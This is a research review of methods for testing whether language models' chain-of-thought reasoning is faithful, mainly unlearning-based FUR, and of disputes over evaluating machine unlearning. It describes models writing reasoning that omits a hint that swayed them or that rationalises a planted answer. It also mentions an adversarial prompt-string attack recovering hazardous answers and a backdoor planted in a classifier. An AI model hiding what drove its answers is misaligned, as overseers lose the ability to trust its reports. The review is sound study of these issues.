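Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.80, and this falls to 0.30 after it unlearns a sentence. The soft score is 0.50. The hard score depends on whether another option is now more likely than A. If the other three options now have 0.45, 0.15 and 0.10, the answer has changed and the hard score is 1. If they have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, A is still the most likely answer, and unlearning this sentence alone does not make the hard score 1. With only two options, a fall to 0.30 always changes the answer.

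### Comparison with inserted mistakes

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with up to 8 billion weights on four data sets. ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA contain science questions, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and Sports asks whether statements about sport are plausible. They used about 230 questions from each. The chains of thought averaged about six sentences in Sports and about eight in the other three data sets.

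Average efficacy ranged from 18.7% to 72.1%, and specificity from 94.8% to 99.5%. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.3 points. The specificity and MMLU results suggest that unlearning did little damage to other abilities, although MMLU can miss serious losses.

Tutek and colleagues compared FUR with Add-mistake, an established contextual test. They had GPT-4o mini put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, then gave the altered reasoning back to the model being tested. In the Eminem example, the new sentence called him a talented mathematician who isn't necessarily good at rapping. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the answer changed, first with FUR and then with Add-mistake.

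| Data set | LLaMA-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.58, 16.15 | 64.41, 31.07 | 40.00, 31.58 | 39.05, 27.62 |
| OpenbookQA | 44.33, 18.04 | 68.60, 45.93 | 60.00, 35.68 | 46.15, 38.46 |
| Sports | 29.31, 29.89 | 64.88, 65.48 | 45.26, 36.84 | 53.99, 52.15 |
| StrategyQA | 30.65, 32.26 | 71.02, 48.30 | 48.19, 30.21 | 22.22, 49.74 |

FUR changed more answers in 12 of the 16 cases. In three of the four exceptions, the difference was within two percentage points. The difference was large only for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where efficacy was just 18.7%, so the unlearning may have been too weak to change many answers.

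Tutek and colleagues suggest that contextual tests may underestimate faithfulness. The comparison gives only limited support for this, because FUR's score depends on how strong the unlearning is. In trial runs on 30 ARC-Challenge questions, LLaMA-3-8B's score was 13.3% at a learning rate of 0.000003, 46.7% at the chosen rate of 0.00001 and 60.0% at 0.00003. At the lowest rate, FUR would have scored below the test that inserts mistakes.

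### Does the correlation with efficacy show faithfulness?

Across the models, data sets and learning rates in the trial runs, efficacy correlated with the share of changed answers at 0.935. Answers changed more often when a model unlearned a step more strongly, and Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' reasoning is generally faithful.

An alternative explanation is that stronger unlearning damages the model more, and a damaged model changes its answers. The trial runs of LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge show both things happening together:

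| Learning rate | Efficacy | Changed answers to unrelated questions | Changed answers to the question itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.000005 | 13.1% | 1.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.00001 | 35.2% | 2.4% | 46.7% |
| 0.00003 | 66.0% | 8.8% | 60.0% |
| 0.00005 | 75.7% | 18.8% | 70.0% |

Across all 75 trial runs, the last two columns have a correlation of about 0.77, so the 0.935 figure comes partly from models that were breaking down. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reported an extreme case in a later study, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, when they tuned FUR for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. At their highest learning rate, the hard score was 100% on all three data sets, but 58% to 69% of the answers to unrelated questions also changed.

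But general damage can't be the whole explanation. In the first three rows of the table, the share of changed answers rises by 40 percentage points, while the share for unrelated questions rises by only 1.6 points. With Phi-3 on the same data set, the share of changed answers rises from 6.7% to 53.3%, and fewer than 1% of answers to unrelated questions change.

The main results for LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge point the same way. Unlearning a sentence changed the answer to its own question 19.76% of the time, compared with 1.7% for unrelated questions. The hard score does give damage several chances, because one change is enough for the whole chain of thought to pass. But if each of eight sentences had an independent 1.7% chance of changing the answer, only about 13% of the answers would change, compared with the 39.58% that did. (The real figure for damage may be somewhat higher, because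 specificity is an average over all five iterations and the last ones probably do the most harm.)

Damage limited to the question itself is harder to rule out. FUR trains the model against particular words right after it has read that question and its options, which might change the answer whatever the sentence means. In one of Tutek and colleagues' examples, unlearning the sentence that directly states the answer lowered the answer's probability. This could happen only because the model has learned to avoid the word, without losing the knowledge that led to the answer. The 20 unrelated questions can't detect either problem.

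A better control is to unlearn text that can't have been part of the reasoning. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, did this with irrelevant knowledge and with text with its words shuffled. Both produced substantial faithfulness scores. Shuffled words don't state a reason, so part of an ordinary FUR score must come from unlearning itself. The difference between the scores for the real sentence and the control would be more informative than either score alone. The 0.935 correlation shows that stronger unlearning changes more answers, but irrelevant text might well produce the same trend.

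### What the model writes afterwards

Tutek and colleagues also had the unlearned models write new chains of thought, to see whether unlearning had changed only the final choice or the reasoning as well. GPT-4o mini compared the old and new reasoning and judged that they supported different answers in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and data set. Tutek and colleagues conclude that unlearning deeply affects the model.

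This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis included only cases in which the model's answer changed both with and without written reasoning. A model that now answers B after reasoning will usually have written reasoning that favours B. The result does rule out one shallow effect, in which the model keeps writing its old argument and then picks a different letter.

### Sentences that people find convincing

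The soft score ranks the sentences in a chain of thought by how much the answer seems to depend on them. To see whether people would rank them similarly, Tutek and colleagues asked 15 volunteers, all master's or doctoral students familiar with language processing, to rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 100 sentences supported the model's answer. The correlation between their ratings and the soft scores was only 0.15. Excluding the sentences whose unlearning had made the original answer more likely raised it to 0.27.

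Tutek and colleagues interpret this as a difference between faithfulness and plausibility, in which the sentences the model relies on aren't the ones that look important to a reader. They suggest that developers may need to train models to write reasoning that is both faithful and plausible. But a soft score that partly measured local damage would also correlate weakly with human judgement. Only one person rated each sentence, so noise in the ratings probably lowered the correlation as well. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

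### When the answer stays the same

If unlearning every sentence in turn leaves the answer unchanged, there are three possible explanations:

- FUR failed to find or erase the knowledge that the model used.
- The model had more than one valid route to the answer, and the others still worked.
- The written reasoning was unfaithful, so the model never depended on it.

A model's explanation can be entirely honest even if unlearning one of its sentences does not change the answer. For example, a model may explain that polar bears don't eat penguins because the bears live in the Arctic and the penguins in the south. After unlearning where polar bears live, it could still give the same answer if it had learned separately that the two animals never meet. Unlearning one sentence at a time makes this more likely, because the model keeps the knowledge in the other sentences.

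Tutek and colleagues therefore call the hard score a lower bound on faithfulness. If FUR changes the answers to 40% of the questions, they conclude that the reasoning was faithful for at least 40%. That conclusion holds only if every change comes from erasing knowledge that the model used. They state this condition themselves, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues' controls suggest that it often fails. When it fails, the hard score can be too high as well as too low, so it isn't strictly a lower or an upper bound.

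A chain of thought can also get a hard score of 1 when the model depends on only one of, say, eight sentences and the other seven are padding. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether the chain gives a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

Even where the bound holds, it covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning, which may be the questions where reasoning matters least. On ARC-Challenge, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy was 81.7% without a chain of thought and 83.9% with one, so it could answer most of the questions without writing anything. FUR excludes the questions where written reasoning changed the answer, although the model evidently used the text in those cases.

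### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

A popular contextual test puts a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B but its reasoning doesn't mention the professor, the reasoning is classed as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava object that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, and what it does list may still be true.

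They used three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that marked the right answers in example questions and the suggested one in the real question. With three small models, about 80% or more of the chains of thought that led to a hinted answer failed the test in every setting. Zaman and Srivastava then ran FUR on the ones that had failed. These are their results for the professor hint, given as the number of chains of thought that passed FUR out of those it could test:

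| Model | ARC-Easy | OpenbookQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 239 of 711 | 25 of 191 | 0 of 83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 of 83 | 32 of 34 | 47 of 56 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25 of 28 | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Most of the Llama models' reasoning passed the test, but most of Gemma's failed. The LLaMA-3-8B results are based on few cases because the hints often led the model to write empty or degenerate reasoning. On ARC-Easy, only 28 of its 318 chains of thought were usable. Gemma's low scores may be partly due to weak unlearning, which had an efficacy of 13.1% on OpenbookQA.

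These results show that two measures of "faithfulness" can disagree about the same text, but they are weaker evidence that the reasoning was faithful. The study deliberately used only questions on which a hint had already changed the model's answer, so even slight damage to the model might change it again. Unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text would be an especially useful control.

A missing hint can still matter when the stated reasoning passes FUR. A doctor might prescribe a drug because of a patient's symptoms and because the manufacturer paid for a holiday. Notes that list only the symptoms would be accurate, and the doctor might not have prescribed the drug without those symptoms, but a hospital checking for bribery would want to know about the holiday. Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests are useful for measuring whether a model reports a known influence, and object only to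 treating the result as a general measure of faithfulness.

They make two further arguments. One is that models mention the hint more often if they get more attempts. For each question they sampled 128 chains of thought, and among those that ended in the hinted answer they estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint:

1 − (ways to choose k that all omit the hint ÷ ways to choose any k)

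With the professor hint and k = 16, this came close to 90% for Gemma but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. It hardly rose with the other hints. Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as a sign that single answers are often incomplete. But a model that mentions the professor only 10% of the time would reach about 81% in 16 attempts. A user normally sees only one attempt, which would omit the hint nine times out of ten.

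They also split the hint's effect on the answer into two parts. The indirect effect is how much the hinted answer's probability rises when the model is given the question without the hint, but with the reasoning it wrote under the hint's influence. The direct effect is how much it rises when the model is given the hint with its original reasoning. If the hinted answer's probability starts at 0.10 and reaches 0.45 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, the indirect effect is 0.35 and the direct effect is 0.20.

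With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on every data set, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The reasoning therefore passes on some of the hint's influence to the answer. It could still be a rationalisation, because any persuasive argument for an answer makes that answer more likely. In one example, the question asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. The model originally wrote that the path must be complete, and answered "closed". With a hint towards "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed, and answered "open". This reasoning may well have pushed the model towards "open", but the hint seems to have determined which answer the reasoning supported.

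### Training models to be more faithful

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to score better on one measure and looked at how the others changed, rather than comparing scores on fixed text. Their framework, FaithMATE, samples 40 chains of thought for each question and scores them on the chosen measure. It then trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or, using DPO, to prefer it over the lowest-scoring one.

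For parametric faithfulness, they use the share of sentences whose unlearning changes the answer. If two of eight do, the score is 0.25. This is more informative than the hard score, because one influential sentence no longer earns full marks. They also have five contextual measures:

- cutting off part of the reasoning;
- replacing a word with its opposite;
- replacing all the reasoning with dots;
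- paraphrasing the reasoning, which should leave the answer unchanged;
- comparing which words of the question matter to the reasoning and which matter to the answer.

The experiments covered three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Counting each combination of model, kind of training and contextual measure as one case, training for parametric faithfulness improved the contextual score in 24 of 30 cases on OpenbookQA and in 23 of 25 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of faithfulness are linked and that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable to train for.

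The LogiQA total leaves out a run in which Llama 3.1 8B learned by imitation. In that run, four of the five contextual scores fell and the fifth rose by 0.0001. Including it would bring the LogiQA total to 24 of 30, the same as on the other data set, or 80% across both. Training on the contextual measures improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), with no runs left out. By this comparison, the two directions are about equally consistent.

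Parametric training looks somewhat better in another comparison. It improved the four measures that alter the reasoning in 36 of 48 cases (75%), counting the excluded run. Training on one of those four measures improved the other three in 96 of 144 cases (67%).

Most gains were small. On OpenbookQA, parametric training raised the share of influential sentences by an average of about five percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B and DPO, it also raised the score for replacing the reasoning with dots by 0.027, on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered the paraphrasing score by 0.032. Sampling error can't account for most of the changes, because 43 of the 50 confidence intervals for Llama on OpenbookQA exclude zero.

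It is less clear that faithfulness caused the gains. Accuracy on OpenbookQA also rose in every run, by six to eight percentage points on average, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the task. Training on randomly chosen pairs of chains would show how much of it does. The parametric score also shares FUR's problem with local damage. A model could raise its score by writing sentences that repeat the words of its answer, because unlearning those sentences would disturb the answer more. Sun and colleagues found that some high-scoring reasoning became more explicit about the relevant facts, while other examples barely changed.

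### Larger models trained to reason

All three research groups ran FUR only on models with at most 8 billion weights, none of them specially trained for long reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava also tested two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, but only with the other measures. Replacing Qwen's reasoning with dots changed 47 of 65 answers classified as unfaithful under the hint test in one setting with the black-squares hint, and none of 160 such answers in another setting with the metadata hint.

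FUR has stayed small partly because it is slow. Sun and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per question on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip, compared with 0.04 seconds for cutting the reasoning short. If their chains of thought had about eight sentences, a chain of 200 sentences would take more than eight hours on a model of the same size. FUR also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot run it on closed models.

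FUR is also a poor fit for the mathematics and programming problems that reasoning models often work on. Sun and colleagues point out that numbers and operators appear in many unrelated calculations. Making "7" less likely in one solution doesn't erase a particular piece of knowledge, and it may disrupt other calculations that need a 7. Reasoning models also solve many hard problems only by writing out the steps, and FUR would exclude these because the answer given without the steps would differ.

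The unlearning itself may be too destructive. *CiPO* (2026) used NPO to remove knowledge of real people from a version of Llama 8B trained on the reasoning of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The unlearned model stopped producing its usual reasoning altogether. FUR's five small updates on one sentence are much milder than unlearning a whole data set, but the result suggests that unlearning can break the ability it is meant to measure.

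For larger models, most of the evidence therefore comes from tests that use hints. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention hints much more often than other models do. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a study of 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion weights found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted a model's rate better than size did. Because hint tests don't change the weights, they have the same limitation that motivated Tutek and colleagues. *Lie to Me* (2026) lists FUR as a causal alternative to inspecting the text afterwards.

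Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, changed the weights of reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters to plant a false memory rather than remove knowledge. They fine-tuned a model to give a particular wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly, then let it reason as usual and checked whether it ended with the planted answer. In a separate test, they left the weights unchanged and added a misleading remark to the reasoning, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is B".

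Both changes altered answers in every model. When Wang, Li and colleagues combined them and made them point to different wrong answers, a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave the planted answer 38.1% of the time and the remark's answer 37.8% of the time. Both changes affected larger models less, and affected all models less on mathematics and logic. They also had less effect on models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, than on models trained by distillation, which imitates another model's reasoning.

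Distilled models were also more likely to write reasoning that led neatly to the planted answer. This reasoning was almost certainly made up to justify a memorised answer, because the original model had reasoned to a different one. It would therefore be a useful test case for FUR, which should give it a low score. The planted memories may be unusually strong, though, since the model saw each one in eight passes of training. The experiment shows that a memorised answer can override reasoning, but not how often this happens with knowledge learned in ordinary training.

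Wang, Li and colleagues also used NPO to change how a model learns to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model gets the same reward for remembering an answer as for working it out. Their method, FARL, therefore adds an NPO step after each reinforcement-learning update, making the model unlearn the direct link between the question and its answer. For the same Llama model, the results were:

| Training | Gives planted answer | Follows misleading remark | Accuracy, mathematics and logic | Accuracy, other subjects |
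|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 37.8% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 25.9% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| FARL | 23.4% | 19.7% | 89.1% | 75.7% |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement, and the NPO step added a little more. If the mathematics and logic scores come from the 147 validation questions, the extra 2.2 percentage points amount to about three questions.

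## The dispute over what recovery tests and retrained models can show, 2025 to 2026

By 2025, many researchers had concluded that unlearning hides knowledge more often than it removes it. Most of the evidence came from recovery tests, in which they fine-tune an unlearned model or search for prompts that bring the forgotten answers back. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that much of this evidence can't be trusted. They don't claim that unlearning works, only that the tests may overstate or understate it. Some tests may teach the model the answers, the verdict can change with the form of the question, and some benchmarks contain patterns that let a model guess facts it never learned. (Three of the critics had helped to create TOFU, one of the benchmarks they criticise.)

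### Re-teaching, question formats and guessable facts

Even a prompt can carry answers into a model. An attack called Enhanced GCG searches for a 100-token string that gets an unlearned model to answer hazardous questions when placed before them. Earlier researchers had used it to reach nearly 55% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying 55% of about 1,300 answers takes about 1,430 bits, at two bits for each choice among four options. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so it could in principle contain those answers.

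To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP questions until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to find a string that worked well on this copy. The same string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the string may just have helped the model to use knowledge it already had. The obvious comparison would be a string found with a model that had not been trained on the answers. The bit count also shows only that the answers would fit in the string, and it is not obvious how a search that uses seven questions could write hundreds of other answers into it.

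To test the charge that some facts are guessable, they wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose significantly, although they describe the training and test questions as covering different people. If no author appeared in both sets, TOFU must contain patterns that help a model guess. A relearning test on TOFU could then raise a model's score even if the model had retained nothing after unlearning.

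The objection about question formats affects the most tests. Tests commonly take a model's answer to a multiple-choice question to be either the letter with the highest probability or the option whose full text has the highest average log probability per token. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on retain data, accuracy returned to about the original level if they scored letters, but not if they scored the option text, particularly for NPO. With Enhanced GCG, accuracy was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when they checked the model's generated text.

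The format can even reverse a comparison between methods. Feng and colleagues measured how often a short added string was enough to get the right answer from Zephyr and from versions unlearned with RMU and NPO. Both methods reduced the success rate slightly when the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, and a lot when that letter had to be the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU mostly reduced the rate, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

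Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible (minimal information injection) and cover the ways in which people will use the model (downstream task awareness). They want researchers to publish an information budget for each attack and to report results in several formats. They also recommend tests of memorisation, but only to show that a model has not forgotten a passage, as when it still recites the passage from a very short prompt. A model that fails such a test may still retain the passage's content.

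### Tests with controls

These objections are weaker against some recovery tests than others. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. After fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five harmless examples are very unlikely to have taught it the answers to some 400 questions.

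Deeb and Roger had already avoided re-teaching by retraining only on facts independent of the ones they tested. However, their control, a model that had never learned the facts, covers only the invented birthdays. For historical events, MMLU and WMDP, they had no model that lacked just those facts, so whether the questions are independent is a matter of judgement. The best-controlled evidence of suppression is therefore RMU's high recovery rate on the birthdays, although the other two methods did fairly well on that data set.

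The objection about formats is weaker against claims that knowledge remains in the weights. Deeb and Roger's tests used only multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show that a user could get the model to write out the answers. But if a model picks the right year much more often than chance, and nothing in the retraining could have revealed it, the weights must contain some information about the year, even if the model fails to produce it in another format.

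Other researchers have built similar safeguards into their tests. *BLUR* (2025) keeps the information needed for its test questions out of the relearning text. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with a retrained one, training each for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model recovered more of the forgotten attribute than the retrained model learned. Results on other data sets were very different, and each figure comes from a single run.

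### Training order and the retrained model

The retrained model is the natural control for such tests, but some unlearning methods may be unable to reproduce it. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) note that developers train language models in stages, such as general text, then instructions, then safety. The order of these stages affects the final weights. They call an unlearning method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set, as gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO do when they have no retain term. Such a method usually has no information about the order of training.

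They define retrain equivalence as an average squared difference of at most ε between the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models on a test set. Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than are needed to fit the data. Two models train on the same two data sets in opposite orders, with a penalty in each stage for moving away from the previous weights. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on the forget set. The difference between their weights after t steps is

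(I + M)ᵗ × initial difference

where I is the identity matrix and M depends only on the learning rate and the inputs in the forget set. Multiplying by I + M enlarges the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set and leaves the rest unchanged.

With a single weight, an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the difference between the two models by 1.2. A difference of 0.1 grows to about 0.6 after ten steps and 3.8 after 20. Yu and colleagues prove that the squared difference between the two models' test predictions also eventually grows at least exponentially. If both models were within ε of the same retrained model by this measure, they could differ from each other by at most 4ε. Once they differ by more, at least one is more than ε from the retrained model.

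The exponential growth comes from running gradient ascent on a squared loss, which nobody would do for long in practice, and the theorem does not cover NPO. Yu and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five language models with about 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on four data sets: instructions, TOFU's fictional authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three always came in the same order, while the refusals came at any of four points, so retraining without the refusals would be the same in every case. They then made the models unlearn the refusals. The table shows how far the average log probability of a refusal fell after one pass of NPO.

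| When the model learned refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.93 | 2.18 | 0.47 | 1.76 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.66 | 2.21 | 0.33 | 4.00 | 1.02 |
| Third | 1.22 | 3.45 | 0.62 | 3.07 | 2.31 |
| Last | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.86 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when it came straight after the model had learned the refusals, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. In Qwen 14B, refusals even became more likely. Side effects also varied between training orders. For the two largest models, the change in accuracy on school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points. Some models with nearly identical predictions before unlearning diverged within a few steps.

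Yu and colleagues' experiments show that the same procedure can't be relied on to match a retrained model. Yu and colleagues did not train the retrained models, so they could not measure how far any result was from that target.

Training order also affects whether forgetting extends to paraphrases. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model on two wordings of a harmful answer to each of 40 prompts, along with a refusal. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one wording. The other wording also became unlikely for only two of the six training orders. The unlearning method may therefore be only partly responsible when a paraphrase survives.

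Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can have at most two of locality, retrain equivalence, and independence from the model's training history. Developers can give up locality by using retain data, although Yu and colleagues warn that the amount needed tends to grow with the variety of the data. Their result therefore does not cover NPO with a retain loss, the version that did best on TOFU. Rezaei and colleagues' method of subtracting weight changes gives up independence from history, because it needs a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set. Developers can also give up retrain equivalence and judge unlearning by its practical effects.

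### Testing the metrics

Researchers who still use the retrained model as their standard need a reliable way to compare other models with it. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 metrics on versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Thirty models had learned the facts in TOFU's 10% task, in various formats, and 30 had trained on similar data without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random model that learned the facts than to a random one that didn't, so random scoring would give 0.5.

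They then applied two stress tests to about 400 unlearned models. For each metric they left out models that it did not rate as unlearned, and models that had lost more than 20% of their utility. In the first test they rounded the weights to four bits, and a metric lost marks if its score rose. For relearning on the forget set, the metric's own score is

rise for the retrained model ÷ rise for the unlearned model

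with a maximum of 1. If the retrained model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, the result is 0.4. These are some of the results:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Rounding | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
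| Membership test based on loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength did best. It measures how much of an answer a model has to see before it completes the rest exactly. The truth ratio, which TOFU's forget quality depends on, was the most faithful, but models that scored as unlearned on it often regained the facts faster than the retrained model learned them. Membership tests, which estimate whether a text was in the training data, were faithful but unstable under rounding.

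None of the 60 models behind the faithfulness scores had undergone unlearning. The scores therefore measure how well a metric detects knowledge that a model readily outputs, which is easier than detecting knowledge that has been suppressed. The metrics may also rank differently on other models. When *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) tested 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that also accepts images, BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, performed best overall.

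Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods, combining scores for forgetting, privacy and utility with a harmonic mean. SimNPO came first with 0.53 and RMU second with 0.52, while NPO scored 0.15. Another way of combining the scores gave a very different ranking. NPO's utility was almost perfect, at 0.99, but its privacy score was 0.06. On the forgetting scale, where a higher score means less knowledge, NPO scored 0.52 and the retrained model 0.31, which suggests that NPO suppressed the knowledge too much. The tuning may have encouraged this, since Dorna and colleagues chose settings by forgetting and utility alone, reasoning that a real developer would have no retrained model with which to measure privacy.

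Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) object in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* that most metrics check only a few fixed answers. They instead have the unlearned and retrained models generate text, then measure the probability each model assigns to the other's text. On TOFU and on a benchmark for image generators, methods with nearly ideal scores on the usual metrics failed this comparison. Many produced models that were further from the retrained model than the original was.

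### Forgotten phrases in written reasoning

After unlearning, a reasoning model may stop giving a forgotten fact in its answer but still write it in its chain of thought. This gap looks like a sign of memory that an ordinary test would miss. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, tested this interpretation on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

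Researchers trained a reasoning model on 60 invented authors, teaching it to repeat each author's biography in its reasoning before answering. They then applied NPO to the answers only. Next, they gave the model the first six words of a distinctive phrase about each author, such as "The Crimson Tide of Calabar was", and checked whether the complete phrase appeared in its reasoning and in its answer. After the longest NPO run, the complete phrase appeared in 83% of the reasoning texts and 60% of the answers.

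Without changing the weights, they replaced the model's reasoning with a short sentence that did not contain the phrase. The share of answers with the phrase fell from 60% to 37%, and to 20% with no reasoning, so the answers depended heavily on the text before them. In 12 of the 14 cases where the phrase appeared only in the reasoning, the model's answer repeated only the six words.

A repeat of the whole experiment with a different random seed gave a gap of 18 points, but replacing the reasoning had the opposite effect, raising the share of answers containing the phrase from 68% to 100%. On a Llama model, NPO did not reduce the phrase in answers, and the model often left out the marker that ends its reasoning. Without the marker, the scoring program counted everything as the answer, which gave a gap of −92 points, whereas counting the same text as reasoning would have given +92.

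Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that the gap neither proves nor rules out hidden memory in the weights. They suggest the model may be repeating a learned template that NPO never acted on. But the biography was not in the prompt, so a model that writes it out must still have it in its weights, even if it is following a template. Their results do show that the gap can't measure how much knowledge the answers conceal, because its size depends on the random seed, the preceding text and the scoring program.

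### What outputs cannot prove

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, make a more general argument against output scores. They start with a classifier that never learned to recognise cats and add the hidden units of one that did, connected to the output by weights of zero. The enlarged network gives exactly the same output for every image, but a linear probe can now detect cats from its hidden layer. Any score computed from outputs is therefore the same for the original and enlarged networks, even if it compares their outputs with those of a retrained model. Reisizadeh and colleagues had proved something similar for information that softmax hides, but this construction covers every output score.

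Like theirs, the proof shows only what is possible, and it doesn't apply to relearning tests, which change the weights before measuring the outputs. But a simple practical case is deleting a classifier's output for one class, which reduces its accuracy on that class to zero and leaves every hidden layer unchanged.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 14 methods to make small networks forget the digit 3, and retrained five networks without that digit for comparison. Almost every method reduced accuracy on the digit to 0.6% or less, but linear probes and new output layers trained on the hidden features showed differences between the methods. After gradient-based unlearning, a new output layer relearned the digit better than one trained on the retrained networks' features. Some other methods had erased more than retraining would. None of the approximate methods matched the retrained networks on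 every internal measure. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for several methods that look successful by their outputs. The unlearned models' internal activations were much less similar to a retrained model's than two retrained models' activations were to each other. Neither study tested language models.

A further experiment shows why retraining isn't always the right standard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small patch to 1% of the training images and changing their labels. The defender knew of only a tenth of these images. Retraining without that tenth left the attack working 94.8% of the time, because the other poisoned images were still in the training data. Removing a few directions from the last hidden layer reduced this to 1.5%, but one training step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images restored it to 97%.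 After the same step, a classifier that had never had the backdoor stayed at 1% to 2%.

Inspecting the weights would not prove that a model has unlearned data either, because the weights alone can't establish which data produced them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that training on two data sets with no examples in common can produce practically identical weights. The paper concludes that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure, and that the model's owner must give auditors evidence of having carried it out.

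Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer such a procedure for models that combine fixed, hand-designed features with steps that have exact formulas. It matched retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 deletion requests they tried. But the model with hand-designed features reached only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and anyone who could compare the models before and after a deletion could often tell which records had been deleted.

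### What should count as unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use "machine unlearning" only for making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely defined forget set. They would classify NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and training on "I don't know" responses as refusal. By their definition, WMDP does not test unlearning, because it measures whether a model has lost a hazardous ability, without reference to any particular training data.

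Part of their case is that many requests to forget have no natural boundary. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone must decide whether it should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, and the answer depends on the application. A forget set of particular documents avoids this problem, since a model retrained without them determines what should go.

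Yoon, Jun and No also worry about abilities that a model gains from data without memorising it. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn it. The model could refuse every question in that data set and still be better at mathematics because it was trained on the data. They say that the unlearned model should lose this improvement if a model retrained without the data would lack it. They want benchmarks to test for such abilities as well as the forgotten answers.

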